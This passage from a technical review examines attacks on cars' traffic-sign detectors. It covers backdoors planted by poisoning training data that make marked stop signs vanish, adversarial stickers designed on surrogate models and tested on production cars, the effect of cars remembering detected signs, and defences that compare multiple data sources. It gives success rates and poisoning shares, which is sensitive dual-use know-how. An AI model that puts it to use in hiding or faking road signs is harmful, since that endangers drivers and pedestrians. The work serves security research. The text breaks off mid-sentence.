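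Some backdoored detectors perform worse on ordinary images, although backdoored models are commonly described as normal on them. BadDet+ lowered the mAP of FCOS and Faster R-CNN by about one point each, but it lowered DINO's by six points, from 50.4 to 44.4. The two versions of Luo's attack lowered DINO's mAP by 9 and 12 points. A developer who could compare the model with a clean one of the same design would probably notice drops of that size. Dunnett and colleagues offer a proof that their penalty leaves ordinary detections unchanged to a first approximation, but it treats the network's last layer as linear and assumes that the trigger's features are unrelated to those of ordinary objects. DINO's drop in mAP suggests that a real network can depart from those assumptions.

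Whether the stronger attacker is realistic depends on who the attacker is. Dunnett and colleagues argue that developers often hand training to outside services, run it on rented computers or start from weights that someone else has trained. A supplier of pretrained weights could use a method like BadDet+, but a contractor who only draws bounding boxes could not. Dunnett and colleagues planted their own backdoor by fine-tuning networks that were already trained.

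### The results on traffic signs

Dunnett and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset and added a fourth detector, YOLOv5. They grouped signs into broad classes and dropped images containing signs from the catch-all "other sign" class, so they report no separate figure for stop signs. The training set had only about 2,500 images, judging by the percentages they give, and they poisoned half of it for BadDet+.

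They then tested the same models on photographs of real signs with a real trigger, from a collection that Doan and colleagues published with a 2024 paper on physical backdoors. The table compares BadDet+ with the version of Luo's attack that deletes labels, which is the closest to what a dishonest dataset supplier could do. The figures are averages over several fixed trigger positions.

| Detector | Labels deleted, digital trigger | Labels deleted, real signs | BadDet+, digital trigger | BadDet+, real signs |
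|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59% | 15% | 94% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4% | 0.5% | 95% | 62% |
| DINO | 94% | 70% | 98% | 85% |
| YOLOv5 | 65% | 36% | 93% | 66% |

The success rate counts every marked sign that the detector fails to find, including any it would have missed without a backdoor. Such ordinary misses were rare on the real signs, at least for Faster R-CNN, which missed only 0.5% of them when the label-deleting attack failed. Nearly all of the 62% success rate under BadDet+ must therefore come from the backdoor.

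Dunnett and colleagues' results support the claim that poisoned data alone is unreliable when the attacker doesn't know the detector, but not their broader conclusion that disappearance attacks need control of training to be effective. On DINO, deleting labels, which required no access to training, hid 94% of signs digitally and 70% of real ones, and lowered mAP only from 59.3 to 56.3. Someone who poisons a dataset usually can't know which detector a customer will train on it, but the attack's failures on Faster R-CNN don't show that a design like DINO is safe.

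The experiment does not show how many stop signs an attacker would have to alter. The label-deleting attack normally poisons a quarter of the eligible objects, spread over all classes. In the example of 1,000 stop signs, a quarter of the class would be 250 images, or 0.25% of the data. Poisoning only one rare class would give the model far fewer marked objects to learn from, and Dunnett and colleagues did not test whether that would be enough for the attack to work.

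The first of two simple defences tested was more training on 50 or 100 clean images, after which the backdoor still hid over 40% of marked signs in most cases. However, a clean set this small shows little about how far a large second data source would dilute the poisoned data. The second defence, compressing the camera images, did not substantially weaken the attack at any setting that preserved ordinary accuracy.

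### Attackers with other kinds of access

Data pass through many parties before reaching a carmaker, and other recent work assumes attackers at different points along the way. In *ShrinkBox*, the attacker alters both images and labels, as a dataset host could. In *CIS-BA*, the attacker changes only the labels. *MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) considers an attacker who can only place an object in front of the vehicles that collect the data. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) assumes a malicious supplier who trains the whole model and publishes it for others to download.

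| Work | What the attacker changes | Share altered | Result | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkBox (2025) | images and labels | 4% of eligible car labels | 96% of matched detections had a shrunken box | driving images with pasted triggers |
| CIS-BA (December 2025) | labels | 1.5% of images | marked people vanished in 95% to nearly 100% of frames, on average | phone videos of people |
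| DETOUR (April 2026) | all data and training | 70% of images for disappearance | 98% and nearly 100% success on two disappearance goals | photographs with pasted triggers |
| MIRAGE (June 2026) | recorded scenes, labels intact | 0.5% of training frames | 73% of marked pedestrians and cyclists became "cars", 26% vanished | simulated laser-scanner data |

These four experiments are relevant to the stop-sign problem because they provide evidence about the access and the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs, although none of them involved trying to hide a physical or digital traffic sign.

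CIS-BA most closely matches the position of a labelling contractor, because the attacker changes only labels. Its trigger is a particular spatial arrangement of two everyday objects, which already occurs in some of the training photographs, so no pixels need editing. Zhao, Lang and colleagues found the arrangement in 1,779 of COCO's 118,287 training images and deleted the label of the person in each matching pair. They then trained two YOLO detectors with default settings. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, with mAP at the usual overlap standard going from 68.9 to 68.6 on YOLOv3 and from 67.7 to 67.8 on YOLOv8.

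The researchers filmed nine videos with a phone, totaling 17,100 frames. In the six that varied the light, distance and viewing angle, the detectors missed the person in more than 98% of frames on average. In the three where the arrangement changed, they missed the person in 95% to 96% of frames with the trigger and 0.5% to 1.6% of frames without it, so the failures were specific to the trigger. But these three videos contain only two different people and two different examples of the other object, so their frames are not independent tests.

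These results seem to conflict with the finding that data poisoning alone is unreliable, but the detectors and the tasks differ. CIS-BA hides one very common class with a trigger that spans a large part of the scene. When Zhao, Lang and colleagues attacked two objects at once, they succeeded less often at making both vanish than at getting both misnamed.

The attack also needed a minimum amount of poisoned data. In tests of the version that misnames people, the success rate levelled off only once the altered images exceeded 0.9% of the training set. If the same share of the whole training set were needed in the example with 1,000 stop signs, the attacker would have to alter 900 of them, which would ruin the class and reveal the attack. But people are very common in COCO, and for a rare class the share of that class altered may matter instead. A label-only attacker is also limited to arrangements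 that occur often enough in the data.

ShrinkBox makes cars seem farther away rather than making them disappear. Shahzad and colleagues added a trigger to cars in KITTI, a public driving dataset, and drew the cars' bounding boxes slightly too small, so that software that judges distance from box size would place each car about five metres too far away. They poisoned about 590 labels, which is 4% of the 14,800 car labels that met their criteria and 1.7% of all labels in the training set. With the trigger present, the average error in estimated distance rose from about 1.7 metres to as much as 5.5 metres.

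The larger networks needed less poisoned data to learn the backdoor. With 1% of eligible labels altered, the attack succeeded 31% of the time on the smallest YOLOv10 model and 87% on the medium one. A carmaker that switches to a larger network for accuracy may therefore also make a small amount of poison more effective. Shahzad and colleagues tested the attack only on cars, with triggers pasted into the images, but the method matters for signs because a search for missing labels would not find altered ones. The driving software would still detect a stop sign with a shrunken box, but might misjudge its distance.

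DETOUR concerns developers who download a trained detector and so depend on one supplier, even if they collect every stop-sign image themselves. Liu and colleagues used DETR, another transformer-based detector, and chose an everyday object as the trigger, photographed from several angles. Their main experiments paste those photographs into COCO images. Averaged over many positions in the image, the backdoor succeeded 91% of the time on one disappearance goal and 99% on the other, while mAP at the usual overlap threshold fell by about a point or less from 72.2. The supplier in this scenario can poison 70% of the training images because nobody else sees them, so the 70% figure does not apply to an attacker who contributes a small part of someone else's dataset.

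MIRAGE needs the least access because its attacker changes the scene being recorded and never touches a file. Every label is correct, so the poisoned data looks like a normal recording of a car with something attached. Parsons and Li attack laser-scanner (LiDAR) data, in which the detector's input is a cloud of measured points. In a simulation on KITTI, they added the trigger to cars in 16 of 3,260 training frames, and the detector learned to treat it as a sign of a car. When they put the trigger on pedestrians and cyclists, the detector misidentified 73% of them as cars and missed another 26%.

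Parsons and Li's results are weak evidence for a disappearance backdoor. Their control trigger, whose points they had not optimised, disrupted detection of 100% of the pedestrians and cyclists, compared with 99% for the optimised one. Optimising the points made the detector more likely to report a car, but not more likely to miss the person. Their main comparison also doesn't test an unpoisoned detector on the same trigger. A dense cluster of extra points on a pedestrian might confuse a clean model too, so the poison may not have caused the disappearances. The results come from a single training run, and Parsons and Li did not build a physical object.

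### From pasted triggers to real signs

A trigger pasted into an image has nearly the same pixels every time, but a trigger on a real sign is altered by printing, weather, sunlight, and the camera's lens and sensor. Its size and angle also change as the car moves. *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks against Object Detectors in the Physical World* (Doan et al., 2024) shows that backdoors trained with synthetic triggers often fail to work with physical ones, including on traffic signs.

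In the traffic-sign results in *BadDet+*, attacks hid fewer signs when the trigger was real rather than digital. On FCOS, the label-deleting attack hid 59% of signs with a digital trigger and 15% with a real one. The rate for the BadDet+ attack fell from 94% to 60% on FCOS and from 98% to 85% on DINO, even though its digital trigger was made to match the one in the photographs.

The trigger's position and size explain part of the difference. When Dunnett and colleagues trained and tested with the trigger in varying positions, still using digital triggers, the label-deleting attack's success rate fell from 59% to 28% on FCOS and from 65% to 17% on YOLOv5. Liu and colleagues tested the simple BadNets method on DETR and found that a disappearance backdoor succeeded 97% of the time with the trigger where it had been in training, but 16% of the time on average across the image. In another of their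 tests, a misnaming backdoor's success rate fell from 87% to under 10% when the trigger shrank to a fifth of its trained width, much as a trigger on a distant sign appears smaller in a car's camera image.

Attackers can train for such variation. Doan and colleagues proposed Morph, which mixes images of physical triggers into the training data. In Dunnett's tests on YOLOv5, Morph succeeded almost as often on real signs (51%) as on digital ones (54%). But it lowered that detector's mAP by 15 points, and on FCOS and Faster R-CNN it hid no more than about 15% of signs of either kind. Dunnett and colleagues had adapted Morph from hiding one class to hiding any marked sign, which may have weakened it. Zhao, Lang and colleagues avoid the problem in another way, arguing that the relative position of two objects survives changes in light and angle better than a colour or a pattern does.

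Even the figures for real signs come from single photographs, whereas a car takes many images as it approaches a junction. If the car remembers the signs it has detected, one correct detection is enough. Suppose a backdoor hides a sign in 62% of images, the BadDet+ result for Faster R-CNN. If each image were an independent trial, the chance of ten misses in a row would be 0.8%. At DINO's rate of 85%, it would be 20%. Because consecutive frames look alike, misses would tend to cluster, so the true chance would be higher, possibly as high as the single-image rate. Narrowing that range would require measuring detection over whole approaches to a marked sign, which the still photographs of real signs do not do.

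Dunnett and colleagues left out objects too small in the image to carry a visible trigger. A detector that can recognise a stop sign at that size would see it before the trigger became visible, and a car with sign memory would then remember it. This would not protect a car whose detector recognises signs only at close range.

All the experiments described here used research detectors and public or purpose-made test data, so they don't show whether any production vehicle has a disappearance backdoor. Carmakers keep their training data and models closed, and a backdoor that barely changed ordinary accuracy would give outside testers no reason to suspect it until a car encountered the trigger.

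## Attacks designed on a copy of the training data and tested on real cars

An attacker who can read a training dataset but not change it can train a surrogate model on the data, alter a stop sign until the surrogate no longer detects it, and put the altered sign where a car will encounter it. This is called a transfer attack, and it works only if the car's detector shares the surrogate's weakness.

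An attacker who has the carmaker's training images still doesn't know the car's network, training settings or confidence threshold, so the practical question is how much the images help without that information.

### Why an attack on one model can work on another

A model's gradient at an image lists, for each pixel value, how fast the score for the correct class rises as that value rises. An attacker lowers the surrogate's score fastest by moving the image a small step against the surrogate's gradient. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, worked out what the same step does to a second model. If *u* is the surrogate's gradient, *w* is the second model's and ε sets the size of the step, the second model's score changes by about −ε(*u* · *w*). Here *u* · *w* is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the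 cosine of the angle between them.

If both gradients have length 1 and ε is 0.3, the surrogate's score falls by 0.3. The second model's score falls by 0.24 if the cosine is 0.8, stays the same if the gradients are at right angles, and rises by 0.3 if they point in opposite directions. Models trained on the same images tend to learn the same fragile features, which should bring their gradients closer together and help the attacker. The formula is only a rough guide to physical attacks, because it holds only for small steps and a sticker is a large one.

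Adam and colleagues also trained pairs of models to have different gradients, and attacks then transferred between them much less often. Even gradients at right angles give limited protection, because an attacker who has both models can step in the average direction and fool both with a change only twice as large. A carmaker could train its detector to differ from the public ones, but not from a surrogate it has never seen.

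The lengths of the gradients also matter, and they can make attacks transfer more easily one way than the other. If the surrogate reacts weakly to changes in the image and the car's detector reacts strongly, a change big enough to fool the surrogate is more than enough to fool the car's detector, while an attack designed on the car's detector might fail on the surrogate.

Adam and colleagues cite work by Papernot and colleagues on handwritten digits as evidence that hiding a model's details is bound to fail, because an attacker can train a substitute model. That is a strong conclusion to draw from digits, and the results of experiments on signs and cars are more mixed.

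### The first stop-sign stickers

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known attack on stop signs. The team designed changes to a stop sign with full access to the two small networks they were attacking, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, so the attack did not involve transfer. They aimed to make LISA-CNN read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit and GTSRB-CNN read it as a limit of 80.

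"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" tested its attacks on two sign-recognition networks, one trained on the American dataset LISA and the other on the German dataset GTSRB. The team had no German stop signs to experiment on, so they replaced the stop signs in GTSRB with those from LISA. Researchers often present the two networks as evidence from two datasets, but both learned stop signs from the same Californian collection.

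| Change to the sign | Network | Still photographs | Frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-sign poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

Each percentage is the share of images that the network gave the attacker's chosen label. Eykholt and colleagues took the still photographs from 15 combinations of angle and distance, at distances of 5 to 40 feet, so the 80% is 12 images out of 15. The network correctly classified two of the other three as stop signs. For the moving tests, they mounted a phone on a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph from about 250 feet away, and classified every tenth frame.

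These results are weak evidence about a real car's detector. Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of each image by hand, so the networks never had to find it. When they cropped less carefully, the share of images given the attacker's chosen label fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, although LISA-CNN still mislabeled 90% of the images and GTSRB-CNN mislabeled all of them. They argued that an attacker could get a close copy of a car's model by reverse engineering, and left open whether the attack would work without one.

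Another group soon tested the signs on detectors and published the result as *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) accepts that this paper showed the best detectors of the time resisted the attack. After the 2017 tests, Eykholt's group adapted their method to detectors, and this later version is the one other researchers have since tried on cars.

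Attacks still commonly assumed full access, and *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) marks several of the best-known sign attacks as needing it. LISA and GTSRB remain in use. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) names them as the traffic sign datasets to which researchers extend attacks first developed on general images.

### How much the shared data matters

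In most transfer experiments, the attacker's surrogate and the model under attack (the victim) are trained on the same data. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, call this unrealistic. Companies often publish the kinds of network they use but rarely share their labelled data, so an attacker will probably know less about the data than about the model. The assumption becomes realistic when a developer trains on a single public dataset, because an attacker can train a surrogate on the same data.

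Richards and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack becomes when the surrogate model's training data differ from the victim's. They divided standard image collections between a surrogate and a victim of the same design, giving each model half the classes and keeping the size of the training sets constant. They varied the share of images the two models had in common from none to all, in steps of 25%, and separately varied the share of classes in common. They trained each combination five times. They measured an attack's success by how far the victim's accuracy fell on test images altered using the surrogate.

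The table gives the correlation between attack success and each kind of sharing. A correlation of 1 means success rose in a perfectly straight line as sharing increased, 0 means no straight-line relation, and a negative value means success tended to fall as sharing increased.

| Image collection | Shared images | Shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
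| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Judging by the squared correlation, a straight-line fit to the number of shared images accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the attacker's success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, but only about a tenth on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the attacker did slightly worse with more shared images. Richards and colleagues have no theory that explains the difference.

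The results also varied more between runs when the two models shared few classes. An attacker who gets only one try, and whose failure would alert the defender, would have to plan for the bad runs.

Part of the irregularity came from differences between the surrogate's classes and the victim's. An ordinary attack tends to push an image towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, such as a similar breed of dog, which may have little effect if the victim was never trained on that breed. Richards and colleagues changed the attack to repeatedly hide a random selection of the surrogate's classes and average the results, so that it did not rely on any one class. With this masked attack, the number of shared classes hardly mattered. The attack's success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet rose fairly smoothly with the share of images the two training sets had in common, and a single run on part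 of the larger ImageNet followed the same trend.

Once the classes stopped interfering, having the victim's images did help the attacker. Richards and colleagues suggest running the masked attack with no shared images and few shared classes to get a reliable lower bound on an attacker's success. That bound may be too high for a carmaker with its own cameras and labelling team. Even when the two models had no images in common, they learned from random halves of one collection, with the same photographers, sources and labelling rules, so their training was still single-source. The carmaker's data would differ from the attacker's more than any two training sets in the experiment differed from each other.

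The experiment also used no traffic signs, detectors or printed objects, and the attacker could change every pixel directly. LISA and GTSRB have 47 and 43 classes, close to the 50 that each model learned from CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, where shared images helped most, but a similar number of classes is weak evidence that the results would hold for road signs.

Richards and colleagues also tried adversarial training, the usual defence, which adds attacked images to the training data. When they trained both models this way on Mini-ImageNet, the victim did up to 5.9 points worse under attack than an ordinary model, and the drop grew as the two models shared fewer classes. Some of that drop may come from a better surrogate, since they trained it the same way. Still, a carmaker that tests this defence only against surrogates trained on its own data could overestimate how well it works.

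### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks on production cars. They chose the three that, in outdoor tests with printed signs, had hidden the signs from models other than the one used to design the attack. These were the detector version of RP2, the Eykholt group's method; SIB, from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019); and FTE, from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). Nobody had released code for any of them, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers.

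The researchers designed each altered sign on two surrogate models, the one-stage detector YOLOv5 and the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN. For stop signs, they downloaded versions of both already trained on COCO. For 25 mph speed limit signs, they trained both on ARTS, the Vermont dataset.

The four cars are from model years 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues name five models, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but one is a decoy included to protect the manufacturers. Car 1 recognised only stop signs, Car 2 recognised both stop signs and speed limit signs, and Cars 3 and 4 recognised only speed limit signs. These five pairs of car and sign type, combined with three attacks and two surrogates, give thirty combinations.

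Wang and colleagues drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. They started about 50 metres away, beyond the distance at which the cars detected normal signs. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which for a stop sign means before the car passes it. The cars displayed every unaltered sign in every run.

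| Attack | Success on its surrogate (original paper) | Success on its surrogate (rebuilt) | Transfer to other models (original paper) | Combinations that worked on cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Only two of the thirty combinations worked, and both hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs. These were RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLOv5. Each attack failed when designed on the other model. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers.

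The published transfer rates predicted the results on real cars poorly. RP2 had the lowest rate but hid the sign from Car 2 every time. FTE, which had the highest, failed on all four cars that Wang and colleagues tested, although the 2022 paper on FTE had reported success against one production car of an unnamed model.

With only three runs per combination, an attack that succeeds 60% of the time would still fail all three in about 6% of tests, so some of the 28 failed combinations may have a moderate success rate. Wang and colleagues argue that each run already gives the car many chances to detect the sign, and that none of the combinations had mixed results. More runs would also have taken so long that the sunlight changed. The overall rate is more reliable than any single zero in the table.

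Their estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is harder to accept because it assumes that all of a brand's models use the same system. It counts every car sold by the five brands, including the decoy's brand.

The test does not show how much it helps an attacker to use the same training data as the car's manufacturer. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Car 2 learned stop signs from COCO, a similar dataset, or the company's own recordings. The results could be explained by Car 2's training data overlapping with COCO while Car 1's did not, but also by a difference in network, camera or threshold. Wang and colleagues suggest that some commercial systems may be weaker than research models because engineers tuned them to avoid false alarms, or because new designs take years to reach a car.

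Both stop-sign surrogates were trained on COCO, but each successful attack worked with only one of them. The attacker's dataset and the car were the same in each comparison, so the surrogate's design determined whether the attack transferred. Having the right dataset may help an attacker, but it isn't enough to make an attack transfer.

Keeping the data secret also matters less when an attacker can practice first. Richards and colleagues assume an attacker who has one chance and sees no response from the victim. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, borrowed and rented four cars and could see on the dashboard after each pass whether the attack had worked.

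### Sign memory and the whole approach

While investigating why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues found that Cars 2, 3 and 4 had sign memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there, while Car 1 never did. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically retains it for less than three seconds.

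Suppose the approach to a junction is divided into ten stretches, and an altered sign has a 90% chance of escaping detection in each. To defeat a car that remembers signs it has detected, the sign must escape detection in all ten. If the stretches are independent, the chance of that is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The average success rate over the ten stretches would still be 90%.

Because misses tend to cluster, as they would with a backdoor, the true figure probably lies somewhere between 35% and 90%.

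Wang and colleagues turned the idea into a system-level success rate for hiding attacks:

SysHA = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ)^(*d* / (*n* · *v* · *t*))

Here *d* is the distance at which the detector normally finds the sign. The researchers divide this distance into *n* stretches, and *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the shares of frames, stretch by stretch, in which the attack hides the sign. The car's speed is *v*, and *t* is the shortest time a detection takes to enter the car's memory. The car covers *v* · *t* metres in that time, so *d* / (*v* · *t*) is the number of chances it has to store the sign in its memory.

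Outsiders don't know *t*. The shortest display that Wang and colleagues tried was one second, and the cars with memory always remembered it, so *t* is one second or less. For an attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames throughout the last 30 metres, with the car travelling at 30 mph, the formula gives 79% if *t* is one second and 0.9% if *t* is a single frame, about a twentieth of a second. Wang and colleagues therefore average over values of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

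Speed also has a large effect. With *t* at one second, the same attack would succeed 79% of the time at 30 mph but only 24% at 5 mph, because the slower car has six times as many chances to detect the sign. Some attacks that failed on the car-park roof might therefore work on a road. The two that succeeded there also look more serious, because they kept the sign hidden from Car 2 for more than ten seconds at a time, assuming it normally detects signs from 30 metres.

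Wang and colleagues printed the three attacks and tested them outdoors on research detectors, first the ones used to design the attacks and then six others.

| Attack | Model used in the design, frames hidden | Same, system level | Six other detectors, frames hidden | Same, system level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

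Even when the attacker has full access, two of the attacks have almost no effect at the system level. RP2 hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so a car that remembers signs it has detected would nearly always have detected this one in time to display it.

RP2 and FTE have higher system-level rates against the six unfamiliar detectors than against their own, probably because the figures for the six are averages over detectors that differ greatly in vulnerability. If all six were equally vulnerable, RP2's average rates would give a system-level rate of only about 4% by the same formula. The published rate is 14.5%, which suggests that the altered sign fooled one or two detectors through most of the approach and the rest hardly at all. The production cars showed a similar pattern, with two of the attacks fooling one car in every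 run and three cars never fooled. The six detectors probably came with COCO weights, and so had the same training images as the surrogates, yet the attacks rarely fooled most of them.

Sign memory cannot explain why Car 2 was vulnerable and Car 1 was not, because Car 2 had it and Car 1 did not. Both successful attacks worked on Car 2, while no attack hid the stop sign from Car 1. Car 1's protection came from its detector or another part of the system. The scoring may also have helped, because a stop sign could count as recognised even if it appeared on the display only briefly before the car passed.

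### When a late detection is no use

The system-level rate counts a hiding attack as a failure if the car detects the sign at any point before passing it. That works for a car that only shows the sign on its dashboard, but a car that has to brake must detect the sign early enough to stop. At 30 mph, a car braking hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 13 metres to stop, not counting any software delay.

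With full access to the detector, SIB hid the sign in at least 99% of frames at every distance beyond 15 metres, and in 57% to 85% of frames closer in. Its system-level rate is 45.1%, but going by the per-frame figures, it would nearly always delay the first detection until the car was within about 15 metres, leaving almost no room to stop. The attack would score as far more dangerous on a metric based on braking distance than on one based on the display.

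Simulated driving supports the concern about delay. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues, 2025) reports that a car in the driving simulator CARLA braked late for a stop sign whose surface had been altered. This doesn't show that a production system would do the same. Wang and colleagues recorded only displays, so their results don't show how a car that brakes for stop signs would have behaved.

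Eykholt and colleagues had considered another design, in which a car takes a majority vote over several frames. An attack that changes the label in 84.8% of frames usually succeeds against such a vote. With sign memory, the result depends on the carmaker's choices. Wang and colleagues point out that a car might let a later reading replace an earlier one, or might keep the first. If it keeps the first, the result depends on what the car reads over the most distant stretch. A car might also show a stop sign and a speed limit together, and nobody has defined what counts as a successful attack in that case.

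### False signs on production cars

Sign memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because one false detection anywhere on the approach is enough. Wang and colleagues give the example of an approach with two stretches, where an attack always fails in the first and always succeeds in the second. The average success rate is 50% whether the attack hides a real sign or creates a false one, but a car with memory always recognises the real sign and always accepts the false one. In the ten-stretch example, a false sign with a 10% chance of fooling the car in each stretch succeeds 65% of the time if the stretches are independent.

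SIB includes a hiding attack and a false-sign attack. At the system level, the hiding attack succeeded 45.1% of the time with full access and 12.4% of the time against other detectors. The false-sign attack succeeded 87.6% and 64.2% of the time, respectively.

A later test on production cars fits this pattern. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that a detector identifies as a road sign but most people do not. They drove two production cars past the pictures ten times in each scenario while an observer in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, they moved the car away to clear its memory. The cars displayed the false sign 97% of the time. One car didn't recognise stop signs, so the test used a 5 km/h speed limit sign and a children-crossing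 warning instead.

Ma and colleagues did not try to hide a stop sign, so the 97% is not direct evidence of whether that would work. It does weaken the idea that production systems are generally hard to attack using public models, because the pictures came from work on YOLOv5, a public detector.

The experiments also show how much an attack's success can depend on its surrogate, the detector it was designed on. In simulated scenes, SIB's false stop sign fooled its surrogate 98.6% of the time, Faster R-CNN 20.4% of the time, and six other detectors less than 7% of the time. The generated pictures fooled the same eight detectors 82.7% of the time on average.

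Without extra guidance, the generated pictures worked 82.2% of the time for stop signs and 14.6% for Chinese speed limit signs. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to the image generator's training data, which included many American stop signs and few Chinese speed limit signs. For a sign as familiar as the stop sign, an attacker can use general-purpose models, so a carmaker gains less by keeping its own sign photographs private.

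In simulation, the new false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while the older attacks never did. Detectors recognised the older pictures only at close range, which left the software too little time to react. Memory makes a false sign easier to establish, but detectors must still recognise the sign early enough for the car to respond.

### The same arithmetic for a backdoor

None of these experiments involved poisoned training data. The claims that follow about disappearance backdoors are inferences from the sign-memory figures and the poisoning results, which come from separate studies.

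A backdoor doesn't depend on a weakness carrying over from a surrogate to the car's model, the step at which 28 of the 30 combinations failed, because training has already put the weakness into the car's model.

The earlier estimate for backdoors treated ten images as ten chances to detect the marked sign. The system-level formula calculates the number of chances from the car's speed and the time it needs to remember a sign. Suppose the car covers 30 metres at 30 mph, it needs one second to remember a sign, and the attack's success rate is the same at every distance. The 62% that Dunnett and colleagues measured for BadDet+ on Faster R-CNN then becomes 34% for the whole approach, and the 85% on DINO becomes 70%. The rate for the attack that only deletes labels falls from 15% on FCOS to about 1%. If the car needs only a tenth of a second to remember a sign, even the 85% on DINO falls below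 3%. These estimates would be higher if the misses came in clusters.

Sign memory is probably more useful against a backdoor than against a sticker like SIB, because a backdoor's trigger is hardest to make out from far away, where SIB hid the sign best. An attacker could use a larger trigger, but it would be more noticeable.

### Maps and other sensors

A car can still get information about a hidden stop sign from another source, such as a map. The tests on production cars provide little evidence of how much this helps. Wang and colleagues put up their signs temporarily on a car-park roof, so no map could have contained them. A map therefore can't have caused the attacks to fail, but the tests also left out any help a map would have given at a real junction.

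They also looked for evidence that the cars combine the camera with other sources. For 12 of the 13 brands that offer sign recognition, including all those tested, the websites and manuals mention only the camera. Manuals are weak evidence about software. Cars built to drive without supervision may also work differently from these driver-assistance systems.

A map is an obstacle to an attacker who uses stickers, because a sticker on a sign doesn't change the map. As described above, maps are still weak at road works and at unsurveyed junctions. A map could also share a data source with the detector. If a carmaker builds its map by running its own detector over recordings from its customers' cars, a backdoor in the detector could make it miss a marked sign and also keep that sign off the map, provided the trigger was in place when those cars drove past.

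A laser scanner responds to a sign's shape and reflectivity, and there is no particular reason to expect a printed pattern designed against a camera model to change either. The camera-and-scanner system described earlier missed fewer than 1% of signs, but it was tested on ordinary driving data, where nobody was trying to hide them. Combining sensors also means the software needs a rule for when they disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports a stop sign, an attacker must fool both sensors to hide a sign but only one to create a false sign.

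## Using several data sources to limit poisoning

A developer who trains a detector on data from several sources needs a rule for handling disagreements between them. Without one, the extra sources can make poisoning easier.

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of tainting any one supplier's data, independently of the others. A developer with one supplier has a 5% chance of training on tainted data. With five suppliers, the chance that at least one is tainted is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If one tainted supplier is enough to plant a backdoor, using five suppliers more than quadruples the risk. If the attacker has to taint at least three of the five, the risk is only 0.12%, about a fortieth of the risk with one supplier.

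These figures assume that the suppliers are independent. If one contractor labels the images for three of them, an attacker with a 5% chance of getting into that contractor has at least a 5% chance of tainting a majority of the suppliers.

### Comparing the sources before training

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) shows when training can withstand a corrupt minority of sources. In its set-up, *N* sources each supply *m* labelled examples, and the honest sources all draw from the same population of situations. An attacker who knows all the data and the training method controls a share *α* of the sources and can replace everything in them. The developer doesn't know which sources the attacker controls.

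Kearns and Li showed in 1993 that if an attacker can corrupt each example in a single dataset with probability *α*, no training method can guarantee an error rate below *α*/(1 − *α*). At 10% corruption, that limit is about 11%. Collecting more data doesn't lower it, because the attacker corrupts the same share of the new data.

With several sources, Konstantinov and colleagues prove that the error can come as close as the developer likes to that of the best available model, provided that the attacker controls fewer than half of the sources and each source has enough examples. Their method compares the sources using a measure called the discrepancy distance:

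*d*(*S*ᵢ, *S*ⱼ) = the largest value, over all models *h* that training could produce, of |error of *h* on *S*ᵢ − error of *h* on *S*ⱼ|

If a model gets 3% of one supplier's examples wrong and 40% of another's, the distance between the two datasets is at least 0.37. If every model does about equally well on both, the datasets are interchangeable for training, even if a person can see differences between them.

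The filter then works as follows:

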